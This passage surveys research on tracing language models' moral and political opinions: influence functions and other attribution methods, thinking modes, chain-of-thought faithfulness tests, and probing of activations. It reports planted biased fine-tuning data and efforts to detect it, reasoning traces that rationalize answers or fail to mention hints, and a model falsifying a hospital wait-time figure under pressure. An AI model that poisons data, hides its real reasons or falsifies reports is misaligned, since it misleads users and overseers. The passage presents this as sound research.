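Searching the training text is much easier, but it finds documents that resemble a model's answer, which may not be the ones that influenced it. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The phrase matching in *One Model, Many Morals* was also a kind of search. A web page can contain the same words as a model's answer and have had almost no effect on it, because thousands of other pages contain them too. A search for words about assisted dying could also miss an essay about refusing a blood transfusion, even if that essay taught the model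 the principle behind its answer.

### How an influence function works

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Suppose a researcher gives one document $x$, out of $n$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights are now

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x,\theta).$$

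At a minimum, the slope of this expression is zero. If $\epsilon$ changes slightly, the weights have to move so that the slope stays at zero. How far they move depends on the document's gradient $\nabla_\theta L(x,\hat\theta)$, which is its pull on the weights, and on the curvature $H$, which is how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Differentiating the zero-slope condition gives

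$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(x,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x,\hat\theta).$$

The same pull moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steeply curved. The last step is to work out how this movement changes some output $\phi$ that the researcher cares about:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\hat\theta).$$

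This is the influence function. Each document starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.

For an opinion on question $q$, a suitable output is the log-odds that Bladon and Bent used for countries:

$$\phi = \log P_\theta(\text{support}\mid q) - \log P_\theta(\text{oppose}\mid q).$$

A document that only makes the model more likely to discuss assisted dying tends to raise the probabilities of both support and opposition, and the subtraction cancels much of that effect. But $\phi$ also stays the same when a document makes the model neutral more often and lowers both probabilities in the same proportion, so tracing neutrality requires a separate output.

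A toy model with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates the calculation. It is trained on four documents, two that support a policy (scored 1) and two that oppose it (scored 0). Fitting $\theta$ by squared error gives the average, 0.5, which can be read as the probability of support. For a supporting document, the gradient is $2(0.5-1) = -1$ and the curvature is 2, so $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon = 0.5$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, which removes that document, gives an estimated change of −0.125. Refitting to the remaining scores of 1, 0 and 0 gives 0.333, an actual change of −0.167. In log-odds, the estimated change is −0.5 and the actual change is −0.69.

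The estimate of the change in $\theta$ is too small by a quarter because it uses the curvature of all four documents when only three remain. With $n$ documents it is too small by a fraction $1/n$, which is negligible in a large corpus. The method has more serious problems with language models. It assumes that training has reached a single minimum, but developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss can be flat or even curve downwards in some directions. Researchers also have to approximate the curvature, because for a model with a billion weights it is a table of $10^{18}$ numbers.

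### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three such approximations on small models like GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, because it had probably learned those answers from the sentences the second model lacked. For each item, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on an incorrect one, much like the subtraction in $\phi$. They then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

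In the largest model, the best result from an influence method was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best result was 35% in that model and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts. The approximation that ignores curvature was consistently the weakest.

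In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one aren't necessarily mistakes, because a sentence about Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer without saying what it is the capital of. But the rankings also included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a scoring adjustment that favours very short texts. If the top documents for a model's view on assisted dying didn't argue for it, a reader couldn't easily tell whether the method had failed or the view had come from documents about something else.

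### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence function applied to a single answer can select training examples that match the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that offered violent advice on revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

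Their method replaces the answer with a measurement along a direction inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and some weighted sums of these numbers rise and fall with a trait such as sycophancy. If $v$ is the direction for the trait and $a(q)$ the activations at one layer, the output becomes $\phi = v\cdot a(q)$, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

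To test this, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets in which half the answers were deliberately bad, for example dangerous medical advice. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on how "evil" or sycophantic the model became, then retrained the models without the top-ranked ones. A language model scored the retrained models' answers. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

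One of the datasets contained answers to political survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The bad answers were full of invented statistics and conspiracy theories. But the researchers measured only the two traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find the examples that changed the model's view of Germany.

A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, did best on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on all of them, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with almost 20 minutes for Concept Influence. It is useful for cleaning data, but it is closer to search than to tracing because it ignores how training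 on an example would change the weights.

Tracing an opinion with Concept Influence would require a direction for the stance itself. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that moral foundations can be read from activations, but a direction for concern about harm doesn't show whether a model supports assisted dying.

### Starting from the answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in the opposite direction. They take a text that a model has written and make two altered copies of the model. Ten steps of gradient descent make the text more probable in one copy, and ten steps of gradient ascent make it less probable in the other. They then measure how well each copy predicts every passage in the training data. The influence score of a passage $x$ is

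$$I(x) = \left|\,L(x,\theta_-) - L(x,\theta_+)\,\right|,$$

where $\theta_-$ are the weights after descent and $\theta_+$ the weights after ascent. The method, called DABGO, assumes that influence runs both ways. If training on the answer changes how well the model predicts a passage, then training on the passage probably helped to produce the answer.

Berdoz and colleagues checked this for four generated texts. For each text, they retrained a small model of literary text from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages. The new models predicted the texts worse than models retrained without the passages that BM25 or two other methods chose. For a larger comparison, they used a test that takes less computation. It gives the original model one extra training step on the top-ranked passages and measures the percentage change in the text's probability. The table shows the results for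 the top passage alone and for the top 20 together. TrackStar is an influence method, and Gecko searches for passages with similar meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literature, top 1 | Literature, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
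| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For the factual texts, the top passage had a larger effect alone than as one of 20. For the literary texts, DABGO's top 20 had almost five times the effect of its top passage. The researchers infer that the influence behind a writing style is usually spread over many passages. The influence behind an opinion may be spread out too, though this model learned from only two million tokens, and opinions differ from writing styles.

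Researchers would need to change DABGO before using it to trace opinions. Its score is an absolute value, so a passage that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. Tracing a stance requires knowing which effect each document had.

### Errors and disagreements

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow the weights through training instead of assuming that they reached a minimum. These methods usually assume that the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, but most developers use a more complicated algorithm, AdamW. The researchers measured the true effect of an example by leaving it out of one training step and rerunning the rest of training. With the smallest training steps they tried, correcting the estimates for AdamW raised their rank correlation with the true effects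 from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a small Llama model. With the largest steps, the corrected estimates for the Llama model had a correlation of only 0.28.

In their smaller experiments, the estimates were also worse for examples that came early in training, because the errors build up over the steps that follow. This is a problem for tracing an opinion to pretraining, since all of post-training comes after it.

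Different methods also give conflicting results about which documents matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, or similarity of meaning or wording. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were often right more than 75% of the time when both methods were of the same type, but rarely more than 65% of the time when the types differed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

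This doesn't show which methods are right, and some of them were never meant to estimate the effect of removing a document. But it matters for political questions. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. A critic who wanted to blame a newspaper for a chatbot's views might well find a ranking that put that newspaper near the top.

### The nearest test on an opinion

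None of these studies traces a moral or political opinion that a model picked up from ordinary training data, and no other known study does. The closest is *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment with planted opinions. The researchers added 50 biased examples about abortion and 50 about Joe Biden to LIMA, a clean set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Negative answers increased by 60% for abortion and 40% for Biden, though the researchers asked only ten two-option questions on each topic.

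They then tried to find the planted examples with their method, f-INE, which uses a statistical test because influence scores can change considerably when the same model trains on the same data in a different order. Throughout training, f-INE compares the gradient for a test question with the gradients of batches that include a given example and of batches that don't. The easier it is to tell the two sets of comparisons apart, the higher the example's score.

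For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained just over 60% of the planted examples. The top 20% from LESS, an earlier method that averages the comparisons, contained 44%, and the top 20% of a random ranking would contain about 20%. f-INE's scores also varied less than LESS's across three training runs. f-INE gave a high score to a subtle example that LESS missed, a story about Biden's childhood that ends by doubting his talk of unity.

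This is good evidence that tracing can help find deliberate manipulation in a fine-tuning set. But the researchers knew which examples to look for, and each planted set had a consistent slant. Even so, almost 40% of the Biden examples fell outside the top fifth. An opinion absorbed from millions of web pages would be much harder to trace.

### Why opinions are harder to trace than facts

Researchers can list the training sentences that state a fact and check whether a tracing method finds them. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a model plausibly learns from specific sentences, but removing those sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Researchers can't make a comparable list for an opinion, because a model could learn to support assisted dying from arguments for it, from sympathetic obituaries, or from writing about patients' rights in general.

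The influence may also be spread across so many documents that no single one matters. Suppose a corpus contains 839 documents that favour expanding environmental protection and 217 that oppose it. If a model learned the average, as in the toy example, it would support the policy with probability 0.79. Removing one supporting document would lower this by 0.0002, and random differences between two training runs could easily be larger.

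Adding up the individual estimates doesn't reliably give the effect of the whole group. In the same example, the 839 estimates add up to a fall from 0.79 to 0.63, but removing all the supporting documents would lower the probability to 0. The sum badly understates the group's effect because each estimate measures the effect of removing one document while the other 838 remain. In a real model, the sum could instead overstate the effect if the model also learned the same principle from documents outside the group.

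Wording also makes tracing harder, because an influence function explains the answer to one particular prompt, and a different wording can produce a different stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that many stances persisted across prompting techniques, but that changing the prompt's language was particularly effective at shifting others. According to the paper, this suggests that pretraining data plays a key role. Tracing could test this by checking whether a model's answers in French depend mainly on French documents.

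Researchers can reduce the dependence on wording by tracing an average. For $K$ wordings $q_1,\dots,q_K$ of the same question, the output would be

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_{q_k}.$$

A document's influence on $\bar\phi$ is the average of its influences on the separate answers, so effects that depend on one phrasing partly cancel. Some wordings should state the opposite opinion, with the sign of their scores flipped, so that documents that just make the model more likely to agree with any statement aren't mistaken for causes of its opinion.

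It would also make sense to trace groups of documents and confirm the result by retraining. With an open model, researchers could retrain three copies, each with the same amount of text removed from its training data. The first would lose everything about assisted dying, the second would lose writing about patients' right to refuse treatment, and the third would lose unrelated text, to show how much the model's stance on assisted dying changes by chance. If the first copy's stance changed most, that would suggest the model had learned its verdict directly, and if the second's did, that would suggest it had applied a broader principle.

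## Does reasoning before answering change the answer?

Retraining a model is expensive, but switching its reasoning on or off costs almost nothing. The basic experiment keeps the weights and the question fixed, collects many answers in each setting, and compares how often the model supports a position:

$$\Delta = P(\text{support}\mid q,\text{thinking on}) - P(\text{support}\mid q,\text{thinking off}).$$

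In the invented example of the two corpora, $\Delta$ was +0.10 for one copy of the model and +0.35 for the other. With real models, researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Suppose a model calls an action permissible with probability 2/3 in both modes, and a researcher takes the majority of three answers in each. That majority is "permissible" with probability

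$$m = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.74,$$

so the two majorities disagree with probability $2m(1-m) = 0.38$. More than a third of the time, the researcher would record a change of verdict although thinking had no effect. Majorities can also hide a real change. If thinking lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the majority would stay the same in about two comparisons out of three.

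### Five models with thinking on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran this experiment on five models and 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, violations of the moral foundations, and current issues such as autonomous weapons. Each model answered each scenario three times per mode. Each time, it gave a binary verdict, chose one of six labels for its ethical framework (such as utilitarian or deontological), and wrote a short justification. The table compares the majority answers in the two modes.

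| Model | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed | Average length of trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

When Madur repeated scenarios in the same mode, the verdicts varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. By the calculation above, seven unstable scenarios would produce only about three apparent changes, so thinking probably did change some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts. The single changes for Claude and Gemini could easily be chance.

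Madur infers that reasoning changes the label for the rationale more often than it changes the verdict, which would fit rationalization. But the labels also varied more than the verdicts between identical runs, on 4 to 22 scenarios, as one would expect with six possible labels and only two possible verdicts. The difference may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

Thinking did not shift the models' framework labels in a consistent direction. With thinking on, DeepSeek used the utilitarian label in 48% of answers, compared with 43% with it off, GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and the deontological label slightly more often, and the other models hardly changed. Overall agreement between the models' verdicts was nearly the same in both modes (0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

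On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed in instant mode, thinking seemed to bring them closer. The average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur cautions that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. He also chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in one set of answers, so some of the disagreement would probably disappear in any second set. Likewise, the models should disagree in a second set on some of the 79 scenarios that were unanimous in the first, and they did on four.

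Thinking had little effect on consistency across paraphrases. With thinking on or off, each model gave the same verdict to both versions of at least 9 out of 10 reworded scenarios, though Claude and DeepSeek dropped from 10 to 9 with thinking on. Rewording alone changed up to one verdict in ten, so the 9% of Qwen's verdicts that changed when thinking was turned on is not a large effect.

The results for demographic variants were more favourable to thinking. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing details such as a person's race, age or religion. DeepSeek's verdict changed with these details in three of the ten scenarios in instant mode and in one with thinking on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. If the details were irrelevant, applying a principle should reduce their effect on the verdict, as happened here, but the total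 reduction was four scenarios across five models.

Most of the verdicts didn't depend on written reasoning. This is evidence that the models absorbed them directly from training data, especially since many of the scenarios are textbook cases whose standard answers the models have probably read. But the result is also compatible with models rationalizing verdicts they had already reached, or applying a principle without writing it down.

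The two models whose answers changed least often also had the weakest tests of reasoning's effect. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, about two sentences, and Gemini 3 Flash still does some reasoning at its lowest setting. Longer reasoning might have more effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured cognitive biases such as anchoring under thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and no model's biases reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. Nobody seems to have used this design on moral questions.

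### What else changes when a model reasons

Switching off reasoning can disrupt a model that has learned to rely on it. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), researchers filled in the thinking step of two small reasoning models with a statement that the thinking was finished. The models' average accuracy on questions about social bias fell by more than ten percentage points. If switching off reasoning changes a model's moral verdict, the cause could likewise be that the model was forced to answer in a way it wasn't trained for.

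Reasoning can also change how much a model favours an option because of its position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options with and without explaining their reasoning first. With reasoning, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and reversed from 0.31 to −1.14 in Qwen 3 8B. If the options in a moral dilemma always appear in the same order, a shift like this will look like a change of opinion. Debevc and colleagues, who ran the Political Compass Test with thinking on and off, therefore attribute the difference in results to the two complete procedures rather than to hidden reasoning alone.

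Reasoning also does not reliably make moral verdicts less sensitive to format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of four reasoning models on 1,200 cases, in three formats that differed in details such as where the instructions appeared. The verdicts depended substantially on the format. When the reasoning traces contained verification steps in all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when there was no verification. Verification may not have caused the inconsistency, since models may verify more on harder cases.

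Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, found a more consistent effect in 12 open models. They compared a prompt that asked only for a moral label with one that asked for reasoning first. Averaged over four datasets, reasoning raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the datasets' labels, in every model family. Prompts that supplied values and an ethical theory raised it further. These gains are evidence that reasoning can change a model's verdicts, but they could come either from applying principles better or from predicting the labels better.

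### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

Even when thinking changes an answer, the reasons in the trace may not be responsible, a worry that *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also raised. To find out whether they are, researchers have to change the trace itself. If $c$ is a trace and $a$ an answer, then

$$P(a\mid q) = \sum_c P(c\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,c).$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to write a given trace, and the second is how likely it is to give the answer after that trace. Comparing answers with thinking on and off doesn't measure either factor. Suppose a model supports assisted dying with probability 0.9 after a sympathetic trace and 0.3 after an unsympathetic one, and it writes a sympathetic trace 80% of the time and an unsympathetic one otherwise. With thinking on, it supports assisted dying with probability $0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.3) = 0.78$. If the probability is also 0.78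 with thinking off, $\Delta$ is zero, even though the content of the trace has a large effect on the answer.

The table lists the main ways to test the trace directly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes versions of the first three, and *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the last.

| Test | What the researcher does | Evidence that the stated reasons matter |
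|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the trace short and asks for an answer | The answer depends on how much of the trace remains |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with meaningless text of equal length | The answer changes when the reasons are gone |
| Inserted error or argument | Changes a step, or supplies an argument for the other side | The answer follows the new text |
| Hidden influence | Adds a hint or other bias to the question | The trace mentions the hint whenever it changes the answer |
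| Counterfactual | Changes the fact that the trace called decisive | The answer changes as the trace implies |

Any edit to a model's reasoning might disturb the model, so the test needs a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for arithmetic, where one edit changes an intermediate value and a placebo edit preserves the meaning. In a question about assisted dying, the real edit could change "the patient is competent" to "the patient is confused", and the placebo could reword the original as "the patient is able to decide for herself". Only the real edit should affect the verdict.

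Filler is also a less neutral control than it used to be. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that earlier commercial models gained nothing from a string of dots in place of reasoning, but some recent models do benefit from filler. On questions that require combining three facts, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. If a model gives the same moral verdict after filler as after written reasoning, the written reasoning may have had no effect, or the model may have reasoned during the filler without writing it down.

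*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the early evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biasing features of a prompt could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations, and Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, their traces mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Timoneda's experiment with scripted users would suit a moral version of the hint test. If a model's answer on abortion moves towards the user's politics, a faithful trace should mention those politics.

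Researchers no longer expect a single answer to whether reasoning traces are faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews findings that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the trace, and that hidden thinking may be more faithful than the explanation a user sees. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that a task's difficulty affects whether the trace influences the answer. This makes sense, because a model that already has an answer needs the trace less.

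Comparing traces after the fact is weaker evidence than editing them. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under two conditions, its reasoning usually stayed much the same. That looks like rationalization, though a small difference in reasoning could still decide the answer. For example, two traces about assisted dying could differ only on whether the patient is competent, and that could be the reason for the verdict.

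The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from an experiment on three open models in *MoReBench* (2025). Experts wrote arguments for both possible actions in 30 cases. The researchers recorded each model's choice after its own reasoning, after an expert's argument for the same choice, and after an expert's argument for the opposite one. They conclude that the content of a reasoning trace can materially influence the choice, and they call the models' moral reasoning moderately faithful.

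This is evidence that reasons can affect the verdict. However, a model that follows an expert's argument might ignore the arguments it writes itself. If the inserted argument states its conclusion, the model could also just be repeating that conclusion. Removing the concluding sentence would show whether the premises alone change the choice.

An experiment in *Project Ariadne* (2026) found the opposite. When the researchers forced an AI agent to start from a premise denying human-caused climate change, its final answer was almost identical to its original one (0.97 on a similarity scale). They describe the trace as justification added afterwards. The answer didn't depend on that premise, which fits direct absorption. But the premise is false, and a model with good evidence against it should reject it. The 30 moral cases had a defensible argument on each side, so an inserted argument could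 reasonably make more difference there.

### Deliberation compared with a task of equal length

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether thinking about a moral choice affects a model's answer more than writing the same amount about something else. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on that bonus. The model can report 38 minutes, change the figure to 29, or ask for an extension. It answers once as Dana and, in a separate conversation, says what Dana ought to do. OLMo-3 7B consistently said Dana ought to report 38 minutes, but when it answered as Dana, it falsified the figure in 20 of 32 runs.

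In the main experiment, the model could write up to 512 tokens before acting. In one condition it reasoned about what was at stake, and in the other it restated the situation without evaluating it. The table shows how much reasoning changed the probability of the violating option, such as reporting the false figure. Each model was tested only on scenarios where its earlier actions had shown that the pressure had some effect on it.

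| | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces finished within 512 tokens | 8% | 90% |
| Reasoning compared with restatement | −0.077 | −0.350 |
| Reasoning compared with a restatement that was also cut off | −0.112 | −0.320 |
| The first comparison, with the pressure removed | −0.052 | −0.208 |

Reasoning moved both models towards what they had judged to be right. The length of the text can't explain this, because both conditions had the same limit. The main caveat is that OLMo-3 nearly always had to answer in the middle of its reasoning. Cutting off the restatement as well didn't remove the effect, but the experiment is still weak evidence of what OLMo-3 would do after finishing. When Reblitz-Richardson gave it 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, it made the same choice in 12. The sizes of the two models' effects also can't be compared, because truncation differed between them.

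The models had also reasoned before giving the judgments used as the standard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two answers given after reasoning, instead of one given after reasoning and one given immediately. This would help explain why reasoning had an effect even without the pressure.

The results fit applying a principle better than pure rationalization, because what the model wrote affected what it did. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence to the restatement that named the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect (18% to 64%, allowing for uncertainty), and the rest came with the reasoning.

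To find out which principle was involved, Reblitz-Richardson used another 264 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT models, in which following a written approval procedure harms someone who isn't present. The model could follow the procedure, openly depart from it to prevent the harm, or contact the person in charge, which would be too late to help. Reasoning made both models less likely to prevent the harm, by 0.076 for OLMo-3 and 0.050 for Llama. OLMo-3 became more likely to follow the procedure, and Llama became more likely to contact the person in charge. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, prevented the harm in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered at once and in 65 after reasoning, though this comparison had no restatement condition.

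The models seem to have applied the rule stated in the scenario, not a general principle of avoiding harm. That is still reasoning from a principle, but the prompt supplied it. This behavior is weaker evidence about models' opinions on assisted dying, where a question usually comes without a rule and the model must supply its own premises.

Post-training also affects whether there is a gap between a model's actions and its judgments for reasoning to close. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, start from the same base model. Pressure widened the gap by 0.028 in Meta's version and by a negligible 0.001 in Tulu 3. So the size of reasoning's effect can depend on the training data.

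### Reasons given before and after a choice

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices models made when they reasoned first with those they made when they chose first and explained afterward. The researchers gave a wide range of models 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which group to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status.

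Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight count as consequentialist because they appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. The other eight count as deontological because they appeal to duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The score for a set of reasons is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share.

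Reasons given before the choice scored 0.052 on average, close to an even split between consequentialist and other reasons. Reasons given afterwards scored 0.230, which means about 62% were consequentialist. Models that reasoned first also saved the larger group more often, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always.

The way reasons were classified helps explain why reasoning first led to fewer consequentialist reasons but more lives saved. Treating all lives as equal counts as deontological, but it is also a reason to save five people instead of one. Models that gave this reason more often before choosing also tended to save the larger group more often. A model that has already chosen to save one doctor instead of five criminals needs a different reason, such as the doctor's future contribution, which would count as consequentialist.

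Samway and colleagues suggest that models which choose first rely on associations from their training data and then construct a justification. If so, their answers combine direct absorption with rationalization, while reasoning first gives a principle some influence on the choice. Reasons given before the choice also correlated more strongly with it than reasons given afterwards. But the researchers note that they can't establish causation, and different choices call for different reasons. Comparing only the cases where a model made the same choice in both conditions would show how much the order alone affects its reasons.

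The study also tested the same Qwen 3 32B weights with thinking mode on and, for comparison, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model nearly always saved the larger group either way (1.00 and 0.95), but its reasons shifted from mostly deontological (−0.23) to an even split (−0.01). This fits rationalization, although several principles can support saving more people.

### Reasoning trained to match a person's politics

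Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained models to reason their way to particular people's opinions. They trained a separate copy for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. In the full method, they first fine-tuned the model on example arguments, which for the Swiss and American data another language model had written for both sides of each question. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote several rationales and answers to a question and training strengthened those that scored above the group's average. The score was

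$$R = 0.25\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{correct}},$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the real person's and 0 if it doesn't. The other two terms reward the right layout and length. Nothing in the score rewards a good argument, so a bad one earns just as much if it ends in the right answer.

One copy of Llama 3.1 8B learned from a right-wing American. Before training, the model answered that it is a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others, because everyone deserves an equal chance. After training, it answered that this isn't a big problem as long as everyone has basic necessities and opportunities to improve their lives, because some inequality rewards hard work and innovation. Both answers appeal to opportunity to support opposite conclusions.

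The researchers tested the copies on questions left out of their training. They used macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the possible answers so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common one. On the Swiss candidates' yes-or-no answers, the best model scored 70.7, compared with 50 for random guessing. On the American respondents' answers, which could also be neutral, it scored 45.4, compared with 33.3 for guessing. The copies had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers, but they were far from capturing each person's views completely. They may have learned a principle, or only which political positions usually go together.

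Left-wing profiles were generally easier to learn. To check whether the model's bias was responsible, Berdoz and colleagues reversed all the Swiss candidates' answers and trained new copies of the model. The right-wing candidates, whose reversed answers were roughly left-wing, became easier to predict, but not as easy as the left-wing candidates had been originally. The researchers suggest that left-wing profiles may be inherently easier to learn. Reasoning can therefore support very different starting views, but not equally well.

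This experiment favours a mixture of direct absorption and rationalization, because the training data supplied the verdicts and training rewarded rationales that ended in them. The rationales may still affect the answers, since the model may have learned to use them to reach the right one. Commercial developers could produce the same pattern unintentionally if their raters preferred answers with liberal conclusions. The resulting model would reason its way to those conclusions, and its answers might depend on that reasoning, but training would have selected the reasoning because it led to those conclusions.

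## What do a model's internal activations show about its moral views?

Editing a reasoning trace tests only the part of a model's computation that the model writes down. To study the rest, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that its layers produce. They can try to read a moral concept or a stance from these numbers, or change the numbers and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

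A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for harm, a researcher collects sentences that describe harm and similar sentences that don't, and records the activations $h$ for each. Training then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

$$P(\text{harm}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about harm. But the model may never use that information when it answers.

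Steering tests whether a direction can affect the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activations while the model is running, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the answers move one way when $\alpha$ is positive and the other way when it is negative. A clear effect doesn't prove that the model relies on this direction without steering. Adding a large vector in almost any direction will also disrupt the answers, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size.

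A single direction can mix several concepts. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one token. In a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only 64 of about 131,000 features are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation of what the feature represents.

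### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied these ideas to seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and to their post-trained versions. For each of the five moral foundations, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They also collected a similar number of scenes in which someone breaks an ordinary social convention. The direction for care is the average activation for the care scenes minus the average for the convention scenes.

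The researchers then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. They conclude that models acquire a moral structure during pretraining and that it aligns with human judgment.

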